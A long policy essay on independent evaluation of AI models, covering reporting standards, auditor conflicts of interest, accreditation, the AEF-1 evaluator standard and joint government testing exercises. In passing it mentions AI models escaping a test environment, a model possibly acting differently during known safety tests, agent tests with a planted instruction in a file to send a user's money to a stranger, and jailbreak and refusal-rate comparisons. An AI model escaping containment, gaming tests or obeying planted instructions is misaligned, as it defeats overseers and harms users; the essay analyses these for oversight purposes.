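McCaslin and colleagues recommend that public reports leave out details that would help people build weapons. Those details would go to an independent body, such as a government institute, and its statement about them would be published. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute also argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreaks. Withholding details in this way is a good compromise, provided the independent body can say publicly if they are inadequate.

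McCaslin and colleagues also designed STREAM as a rubric for grading developers' reports, and they illustrate the grading with a stylised example. A high grade would show that a report is complete, not that the tests are good or the model is safe, since a developer could earn one by documenting a weak test thoroughly. Still, an expert can recognise a weak test much more easily from a full report than from a score and two sentences of method.

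OpenAI has a commercial interest in parts of its playbook. The playbook asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own product, and suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. The baseline test makes sense, since many customers use OpenAI's models through Codex. But in comparisons, a company's harness might favour its own models, so evaluators would do better to use several harnesses. The playbook also doesn't settle how to test for misalignment, the area where methods are least settled.

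### What to standardise first

Common standards would save evaluators time, which they badly lack. NIST reports that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, expect standard documentation to take less time, effort and expertise to write and read. Standards would also make legal duties easier to apply. The EU Code of Practice already requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Without shared methods, a developer and a regulator may have no agreed way to settle whether an evaluation meets those requirements.

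The main danger of standardising evaluation methods early is that a poor test becomes compulsory. Passing it could still satisfy regulators after it had stopped detecting anything useful.

A fixed test also gives developers a target. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some companies tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks of general ability. They also point to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. A language model might learn to behave differently in a well-known safety test without anyone at the company intending it.

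These dangers apply mostly to standard tests and pass marks, and much less to standard records. An evaluator's logs, settings, margins of error and checks for cheating remain useful when the test changes, so there is little reason to wait before requiring them, except where a detail is dangerous to publish. A law requiring a specific score on a specific test would be premature, because METR's estimate for one model could halve after a review of the transcripts.

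NIST's outline for a broader testing standard concentrates on how organisations define their objectives and choose an approach. It leaves specific methods to an appendix, partly because they are immature. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for building customised evaluations, which ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. Customised tests are more likely to fit the real use of a system, but they lack some of the comparability that makes standards attractive. For example, a hospital and a bank could both follow the framework and still be unable to tell from their results which of their models is safer.

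METR's time-horizon work offers a way to keep results comparable without fixing a test permanently. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new software, it announced the change, gave the method a new version number and retested models under the new set-up. A standards body could do the same if developers kept older models available for retesting and someone paid for the extra runs.

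## Whether evaluators paid by developers can be independent, and what accreditation adds

An evaluator can follow a standard method correctly and still choose the milder of two defensible conclusions. It has a reason to do so if the developer decides whether to hire it again. California and Illinois forbid auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but the incentive to be lenient usually comes from the prospect of another contract.

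### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a developer and is tempted to leave it out of the report. Let *V* be the profit it expects from this client in future, and *q* the amount by which an honest report raises its chance of losing the client. Let *d* be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* the cost of exposure in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Leaving out the fault pays when:

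*qV* > *dL*

In an invented example, the auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the client and expects to keep the client for five more years, so *V* is $1 million. If honesty raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. Exposure would cost $5 million but has only a 5% chance, so a false report costs $250,000 on average. The auditor is better off lying until the chance of exposure reaches 10%.

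The result depends on the rules. If the auditor had to hand the client over after two years, *V* would fall to $400,000 and honesty would cost $200,000, so lying would no longer pay. If someone rechecked a random fifth of all audits and always found such a fault, the chance of exposure would rise to 24% and the expected cost of lying to $1.2 million. If the developer had no say in who audited it, *q* would be close to zero.

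This pressure can affect an auditor's smaller choices, such as how long to pursue an odd result or whether to call a problem "significant" or "minor", even though few auditors would deliberately lie because of it.

Non-profit evaluators are not exempt, because *V* need not be money. METR, for example, takes no fees, but it uses free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly so, since the company can withdraw them.

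### The experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, run with the state's environmental regulator. The state already required such plants to have outside audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

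Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys). Independent teams took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
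- Independent technical staff made "back-checks", returning to some plants to repeat the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from having better auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

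The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Either random assignment or the back-checks might have done little without the other.

Applying the results to AI is harder still. A second engineer can cheaply repeat a chimney measurement, but an audit of an AI developer ends in a judgement that would be expensive to repeat. Back-checks are more realistic for parts of an audit. For example, a second evaluator could use complete logs to rerun a sample of tests on the same model version. For some risks, there are also very few evaluators to assign at random.

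The regulator in Gujarat could punish the plants, and it was most likely to punish the dirtiest. An honest report on an AI model may have much less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Three failures in other industries

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In the calculation above, the chance of exposure needed to keep the auditor honest would rise from 10% to 20% if the auditor expected an extra $1 million in consulting profit.

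The scandal destroyed Andersen, so *L* turned out to be the entire firm, and even a potential loss that large had not prevented the scandal. One likely reason is that the partners who handled Enron gained most from keeping the client, while thousands of colleagues shared the risk. A firm's shared reputation is weak protection when one team's pay depends on one client.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, so Boeing paid the people who checked parts of its aircraft for the government. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 company survey in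 which 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The case shows the danger of an overseer relying on the company for both its inspectors and its facts. AI evaluators who work inside a developer's offices are in a better position because they remain employees of another organisation. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could undermine their independence by controlling their access, notes or records too tightly. It suggests rotating evaluators so they do not grow too familiar with the company.

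The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German body with official authority to certify medical devices, had approved PIP's quality system for years. It examined procedures and documents, usually on announced visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

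The certifier had apparently done much of what the rules required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. New EU rules adopted that year require unannounced visits and tests of sample products. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the TÜV system, which grew out of nineteenth-century boiler inspections, as a model for AI. That system has a long record of useful work, but its record also includes the PIP case.

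### Accreditation step by step

Factories and laboratories around the world already rely on accreditation, and the same system now covers some AI work.

Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the US body ANAB, are at the top. Their counterparts in other countries review their work, and bodies that pass recognise each other's decisions.

An audit firm that wants accreditation applies for a particular scope, such as certifying how companies manage AI. The accreditation body reads the firm's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and asks how it handles conflicts of interest. It then sends an assessor to watch the firm carry out a real audit. If the body is satisfied, it accredits the firm for that scope and returns regularly to check that the firm still meets the standard.

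The firm can then audit a developer and issue a certificate. This usually lasts three years, with a shorter visit every year. Each layer has its own standard from ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

| ISO/IEC standard | Whom it covers | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 17011 | Accreditation bodies | That they assess auditors and laboratories competently and impartially |
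| 17025 | Test and calibration laboratories | That their methods are valid, their staff competent and their margins of error known |
| 17021-1 | Firms that certify management systems | That they audit consistently and do not certify a system they recently helped to design |
| 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | That they have policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI risks |
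| 42006 | Firms that certify against 42001 | That they also have the specialist knowledge and time needed to audit AI management |

17021-1 addresses part of the Enron problem by normally requiring a firm that has advised a client on its management system to wait two years before certifying that system. No such rule applies to a small evaluator that helps a developer improve its safeguards one month and reports on them the next.

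Accreditation does not change who pays the auditor, and the auditor also pays fees to the accreditation body. Each EU country has only one accreditation body, a non-profit, so an auditor can't easily shop around for a lenient one, whereas the United States has several.

### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

Most accredited AI work so far concerns management systems. ANAB has accredited the audit firms Schellman, Sensiba and A-LIGN to certify companies against ISO 42001. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it against the standard.

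An ISO 42001 auditor checks whether a company has identified its AI risks, put someone in charge of them, kept records and corrected problems. The company sets many of its own objectives and decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It could follow a well-documented release procedure exactly and still approve a dangerous model, because nobody involved has to test what the model can do. The certificate lasts three years, and most of the models on sale when it is issued will be withdrawn before it expires.

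Two later events at Anthropic illustrate the gap. Questions from METR led the company to correct its account of how it had trained its models, and in 2026 its models broke out of a test environment that should have had no internet access. Neither event means that Schellman did its job badly. A good management system should help a company notice and repair such mistakes, but a buyer cannot take ISO 42001 certification as proof that a model is safe, just as PIP's paperwork was not proof of what was in its implants.

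ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer to what people want from a model evaluator, because it concerns the quality of test results. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water has to show that its method works and that it knows the margin of error. An accreditation body could ask the same of a laboratory that tests models for knowledge of virology. But evaluators of frontier models do not yet have a settled method for an accreditation body to assess.

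In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms, and chose to start with the professionals. It planned to bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, and it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with professionals makes sense if standards for the work itself are not ready, although a skilled assurer can still feel pressure from a client.

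The accreditation industry is preparing for more AI work. IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, has joined a consortium on AI quality that UKAS formed with the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. Those companies understand impartiality rules better than most AI researchers do, but they also stand to make money by selling many certificates.

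### Auditors call for rules

In November 2026 auditors began to complain publicly that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls.

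Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods and an independent review of the assessor's work. She also wants accreditation "where appropriate". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds the business argument that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut".

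That last argument openly serves the interests of firms such as Schellman, which already sells accredited AI assurance and certified at least one company that signed the Accord. Rules that favoured accreditation would bring these firms business and could shut out non-profits such as METR, which have done the most searching work on frontier models but have no background in certification. Still, anyone can check the complaint by reading the Accord, and Desai herself accepts that assurance firms do not automatically have the technical skills to judge a model.

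Smaller evaluators make similar complaints. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that accreditation is the infrastructure he would build first, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN said that paid auditing always creates a "perception of loss of impartiality", so someone has to check the auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, said, "Being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible".

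Chowdhury also described a less obvious conflict: in all her engagements, she helps the client define what "good" means, because the field has no clear standards. An evaluator who helps write the criteria may later find it awkward to conclude that they were too weak, so shared standards would improve independence as well as comparability.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An accreditation scheme with weak requirements could make matters worse by becoming another form of audit washing.

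### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which consists of a standard and a checklist that an evaluator can complete for each evaluation. Its lead author is Conrad Stosz of Transluce, and its co-authors include people from METR and SecureBio. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it.

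The conditions fall under three headings:

- **Independence:** The developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. It has to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
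- **Access:** The evaluator needs at least to be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally to examine its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Transparency:** The evaluator describes its methods and the conditions under which it worked, so that readers can judge the findings.

These conditions are stricter than many current contracts. If a developer can veto the text, for example, the evaluator does not fully control how its results appear. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1, according to AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026).

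The letter goes further for evaluators who work inside a company. Its signatories say that these evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers, should be able to speak directly to the board, and should have funding that continues even if they write an unflattering report. The funding requirement is the most important for independence and the hardest to meet, and the signatories do not say where the money should come from.

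In the most detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to one network of funders and staff with close ties to the AI industry. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Shared backgrounds don't prove that an evaluator's findings are biased, and almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked with the companies that make them. But if several evaluators depend on the same donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded separately.

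Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is more useful because it examines AEF-1 clause by clause. He points out that the checklist asks only about simultaneous employment. It therefore misses people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or hope to work there. Medical and scientific journals closed this gap long ago. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

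He found cases of all three kinds:

- One person on METR's autumn study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- A co-author of Transluce's report on how models respond to mental health problems, which covered GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI.
- A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company, and the report's checklist did not show it.

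In the first case, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as his source, so METR evidently told its readers about the talks, even though the checklist missed them. It would be easy to add a checklist question about the past few years and any job under discussion.

AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly rule out control by a rival, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor inside OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI might worry more about its secrets than about a harsh report, but readers have reason to worry about both the secrets and the report.

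No checklist can remove a developer's power to withhold its next model from an evaluator. Bak-Coleman counts this as a gap in AEF-1, but an evaluator can do little about it except disclose it. Adan and colleagues note a related limit, that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. The evaluator also fills in the checklist itself, and nobody checks the answers as an accreditation body would.

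### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Disclosure tells readers about a conflict but leaves it in place. Stronger remedies change who chooses the evaluator, who pays or who checks the work:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI contract | Developer | Developer or donors | Nobody regularly |
| Accredited certification | Developer | Developer | Accreditation body |
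| US financial audit | Company's audit committee | Company | PCAOB |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Independent back-checkers |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Mainly developers, jointly | Accreditation body, in the longer term |

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each of the largest companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what big listed companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference and would have to switch to assessing another company after a set period.

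The sums, though small for the developers, are large for the evaluators. But the formula needs revising, because a developer that rents its computing power might have little capital spending and so pay almost nothing, while the cloud company that built the data centre would pay a great deal.

Control of the fund matters more. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, set up the fund and provide the first money, but that an independent non-profit run it. If contributors could stop paying whenever they disliked a report, the fund would face the same pressure that individual evaluators face now. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this.

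**Assignment by a third body** can work with or without a fund. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out that ISAE 3000, an existing assurance standard, allows a regulator or another third party to commission the check. Accountants would therefore not have to invent a new kind of engagement.

A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each risk and draw from it at random. The developer could object on stated grounds, such as a security problem or an evaluator's ties to a rival. Even if only three groups could do the work and each evaluated the same developers repeatedly, none would have to please them to be chosen. The arrangement would fail if the developer could simply refuse access to any evaluator drawn, so it needs legal force or a firm contract.

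The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one new body to handle accreditation, funding and safeguards for independence. Its premise, that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select, is exaggerated because government institutes and unpaid researchers also test models, but it is fairly accurate for most deep access. A single body would be simpler to run than several, but it could ruin an evaluator by refusing it both accreditation and funding. It would therefore need an appeals process and a board that no company or government could dominate.

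**Cooling-off periods** address the influence of job offers, which none of these payment schemes would affect. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for moves in either direction between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. US law already requires members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client.

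Because the field is so small, an evaluator that couldn't hire anyone who had worked at a developer in the past four years would lose many of the people who know where to look for problems. It would lose fewer if it barred new recruits only from evaluating their former employer. Shares are a separate problem, because Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their stock for some time. They would have to stay out of that company's evaluations until they had sold.

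With **an overseer of auditors**, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor risks more by doing bad work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors and banned them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, so it does not have to negotiate its budget with the firms it inspects.

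Inspection of financial auditors has a mixed record. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common bad work is, but it still suggests that two decades of inspection have not made auditing reliable. The findings also show how much poor work goes unnoticed without inspection, and nobody currently inspects AI evaluators.

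An overseer also has conflicts of interest. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used leaked PCAOB lists to learn which KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect. The lists came through former PCAOB employees KPMG had hired and a contact who still worked there. An overseer of AI auditors would recruit from the same small pool as the auditors and the developers, so it would need cooling-off rules for its own staff from the start.

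## Whether shared practice reaches every developer and every kind of harm

AI evaluators will learn good practice mainly from one another until someone inspects them. Much of this learning happens through convening bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. These bodies can spread a method without waiting for a law, but they reach only the organisations that take part and cover only the harms those organisations choose to study.

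### How a method spreads

Usually the members first identify a problem they share, and a few of them draft a protocol. Several members then run it and compare their results. If the protocol works, developers and evaluators can write it into their contracts, or legislators can write it into law.

In October 2024, for example, the US, UK and Singapore members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, set out to test whether they would get the same scores on the same model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they ran Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, on three public benchmarks and met weekly to compare notes.

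On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the US institute scored the model at 96.4%, the UK institute at 94.8% and Singapore's at 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code and logs, and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

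On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7, and debugging could not close the gap. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two teams had kept their prompts basic. Since each approach was legitimate, the institutes discussed reporting a range of scores instead of choosing one.

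The network ran two larger exercises in 2025. Late that year, its members met in San Diego and agreed on some principles, which UK AISI lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods and report uncertainty. The members could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. In July 2026 they completed their guide for third-party evaluators.

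The last step, adoption, has barely begun. The guide is voluntary. In a footnote, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the EU Code of Practice requires valid and reproducible evaluations, so an evaluator could use the guide to help a developer comply. But the Code came out a year before the guide and doesn't require anyone to follow the guide. The whole process took about 20 months. In that time developers moved quickly from chatbots to agents, and the guide mostly leaves agents for later.

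### Ten languages, then agents

The network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, from French and Japanese to Telugu and Kiswahili. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Native speakers then checked the models' answers and the marks another language model had given those answers.

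Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. An automatic judge that put too much weight on the warning could mark such an answer as safe. The institutes also learned that translating test prompts literally is not enough, because a prompt full of English names is a poor test of how a model treats a Kenyan user.

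In July 2025, nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others placed a trap in an ordinary request, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

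One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The agents did harm less often than these pass rates suggest, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by misusing its tools. France's institute tried a different marking prompt that recorded tool failures separately, which would make the results easier to interpret.

The automatic judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and both were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator who checked a judge only in English would badly overestimate its accuracy in other languages.

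The UK led the other part, on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two models, varying one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI has since seen large gains from much bigger budgets in other hacking tests. The lesson is therefore to find where extra tokens stop helping each model, rather than copy the 2025 token budget.

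Reading the transcripts also exposed faulty tasks. One prompt told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In the easier set of hacking exercises, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the scores probably understate what they could do.

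These exercises spread some skills more widely than others. Adan and colleagues found that in all three, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya moved from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has any documented runs of its own. The records don't show whether they wanted a larger role. Still, an institute that has only written and marked tasks may be unable to repeat the test at home.

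Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network's reports also don't describe any tests of unreleased models. Governments have tested such models through their own agreements with developers. NIST reports that the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

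In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The Claude models followed developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes. The test alone can't establish which company's approach is better, because that depends on how people will use the model. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model that refuses, while a novelist might prefer one that guesses.

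Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially how readily they helped with misuse. Both companies published some results that favoured a competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than ordinary marketing.

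The scores are still hard to compare, as OpenAI acknowledged. In one test, it replayed conversations that human testers had devised to break particular OpenAI models. Claude did slightly better than o3, but attacks devised against Claude might have reversed the order. In a jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make such exchanges easier, and that bodies like CAISI and UK AISI were well placed to help. The exchange reached only two companies, both of which already worked regularly with outside evaluators. It also came too late to affect any release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its results.

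### Four bodies and what they miss

| Body | Members | Main output | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of frontier models | Reports on how members set risk thresholds, test models, reduce risks and use outside assessors | Audits of whole companies; developers that don't belong |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Research and evaluation groups | AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations | Developers that refuse access; evaluators that ignore the standard |
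| MLCommons | Companies and researchers | Shared benchmarks, including AILuminate, a set of safety prompts | Harms that develop over months of use; models that outsiders can't query |
| International network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and a guide to automated evaluation | China, India and most poorer countries; so far, unreleased models |

These bodies also borrow from one another. The government network took 400 of the roughly 700 English prompts for its second exercise from AILuminate. The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, asked NIST in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI to a planned testing standard, and pointed to four of its own reports as a record of current practice.

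Borrowing from another body's documents saves work, but it can also repeat their omissions. For example, if NIST based its appendix mainly on the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment, a standard for everyone could leave out audits of companies even though no one had decided they were unimportant.

### Harms that fall outside the rules

Brundage and colleagues compared the risks they want auditors to examine with those that company policies and three legal texts covered in January 2026:

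| Kind of risk | Company policies | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour by AI systems | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social harms, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

Social harms get the least coverage, even though they affect ordinary users most directly. The comparison predates the Illinois law, but that law defines risks in nearly the same way as the other two states' laws. An auditor in Illinois could therefore probably find a company fully compliant without checking whether its chatbot encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves.

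Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses. The categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and serious harm. This is good evidence that the categories aren't missing a common type of incident. It is weaker evidence about slow harms, because the database records events that somebody noticed and reported.

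The gap has practical causes. An evaluator can check in an afternoon whether a model will write a phishing email, but emotional dependence develops over weeks or months, in only some users, and much of the evidence is in private conversations that the developer holds. Studying it properly would require either access to those conversations, with strong privacy protection, or a long trial with volunteers. Evaluators can study parts of the problem more quickly, as Transluce did when it tested how models respond to people with mental health problems.

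Developers also report little about other effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' reports with evaluations by outsiders. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But only the developer knows where it got its training data and how it treats the workers who filter disturbing material, so outsiders can't find out on their own, even with better methods for testing models.

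Adan and colleagues note that the same study found people from the Global South underrepresented both among evaluators and in what the evaluations covered. That could leave some harms untested. In the joint exercises, for example, Kenya's institute contributed tasks based on frauds common in its region, which the other institutes might not have thought to include.

### Developers that shared practice doesn't reach

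Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to test because nobody needs the developer's permission, which is one reason the government network has relied on them so heavily. It is harder for shared practice to cover what users do with a model after the test, because a forum can't invite thousands of unknown people to agree on a protocol. Shared practice is most useful before release, when the developer can still run a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

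Chinese developers are largely outside these arrangements. China has no institute in the government network. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models uninvited, so the company had no say in the method and little reason to adopt it.

A new group has made a modest start on biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, bring together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) says the group will work on a common reporting template and on how to tell when two results are comparable. In one planned exercise, every participant will use the same finding to decide whether to release a model. If they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different threats or accept different levels of risk. The group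 won't evaluate individual models or certify anyone's results. It doesn't publish its membership, so outsiders can't tell which Chinese organisations take part.

The US state laws have a revenue threshold, so they mostly leave out smaller developers. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a very large model without meeting the main requirements. The EU's threshold is based on computing power, so it would cover that start-up if it put the model on the European market. Voluntary forums could fill some of the gap, but a company with 30 employees may have nobody to spare for working groups.

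Models that developers use only internally are the hardest to reach. Neither the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange nor the network's published exercises covered any of them. The main exception is METR's voluntary exercise with four companies in early 2026.

### Audits without common criteria: the Digital Services Act

A law can cover every large company in a sector without producing comparable results. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Each company hires its own auditor, whose opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative.

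The Act states many of the companies' duties in general terms, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks their services create. The auditor has to turn those terms into something it can check, and it can use the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance.

Suppose two video platforms both promise to protect teenagers from content about self-harm. The first platform's auditor reads its policy, interviews the staff responsible and confirms that they follow it. The second platform's auditor sets up test accounts posing as 14-year-olds and records what the platform recommends. Each auditor could reasonably give a positive opinion, but a parent would learn much more from the second audit. If the second, stricter auditor gave a negative opinion, a regulator that compared only the opinions might conclude that the second platform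 was more dangerous.

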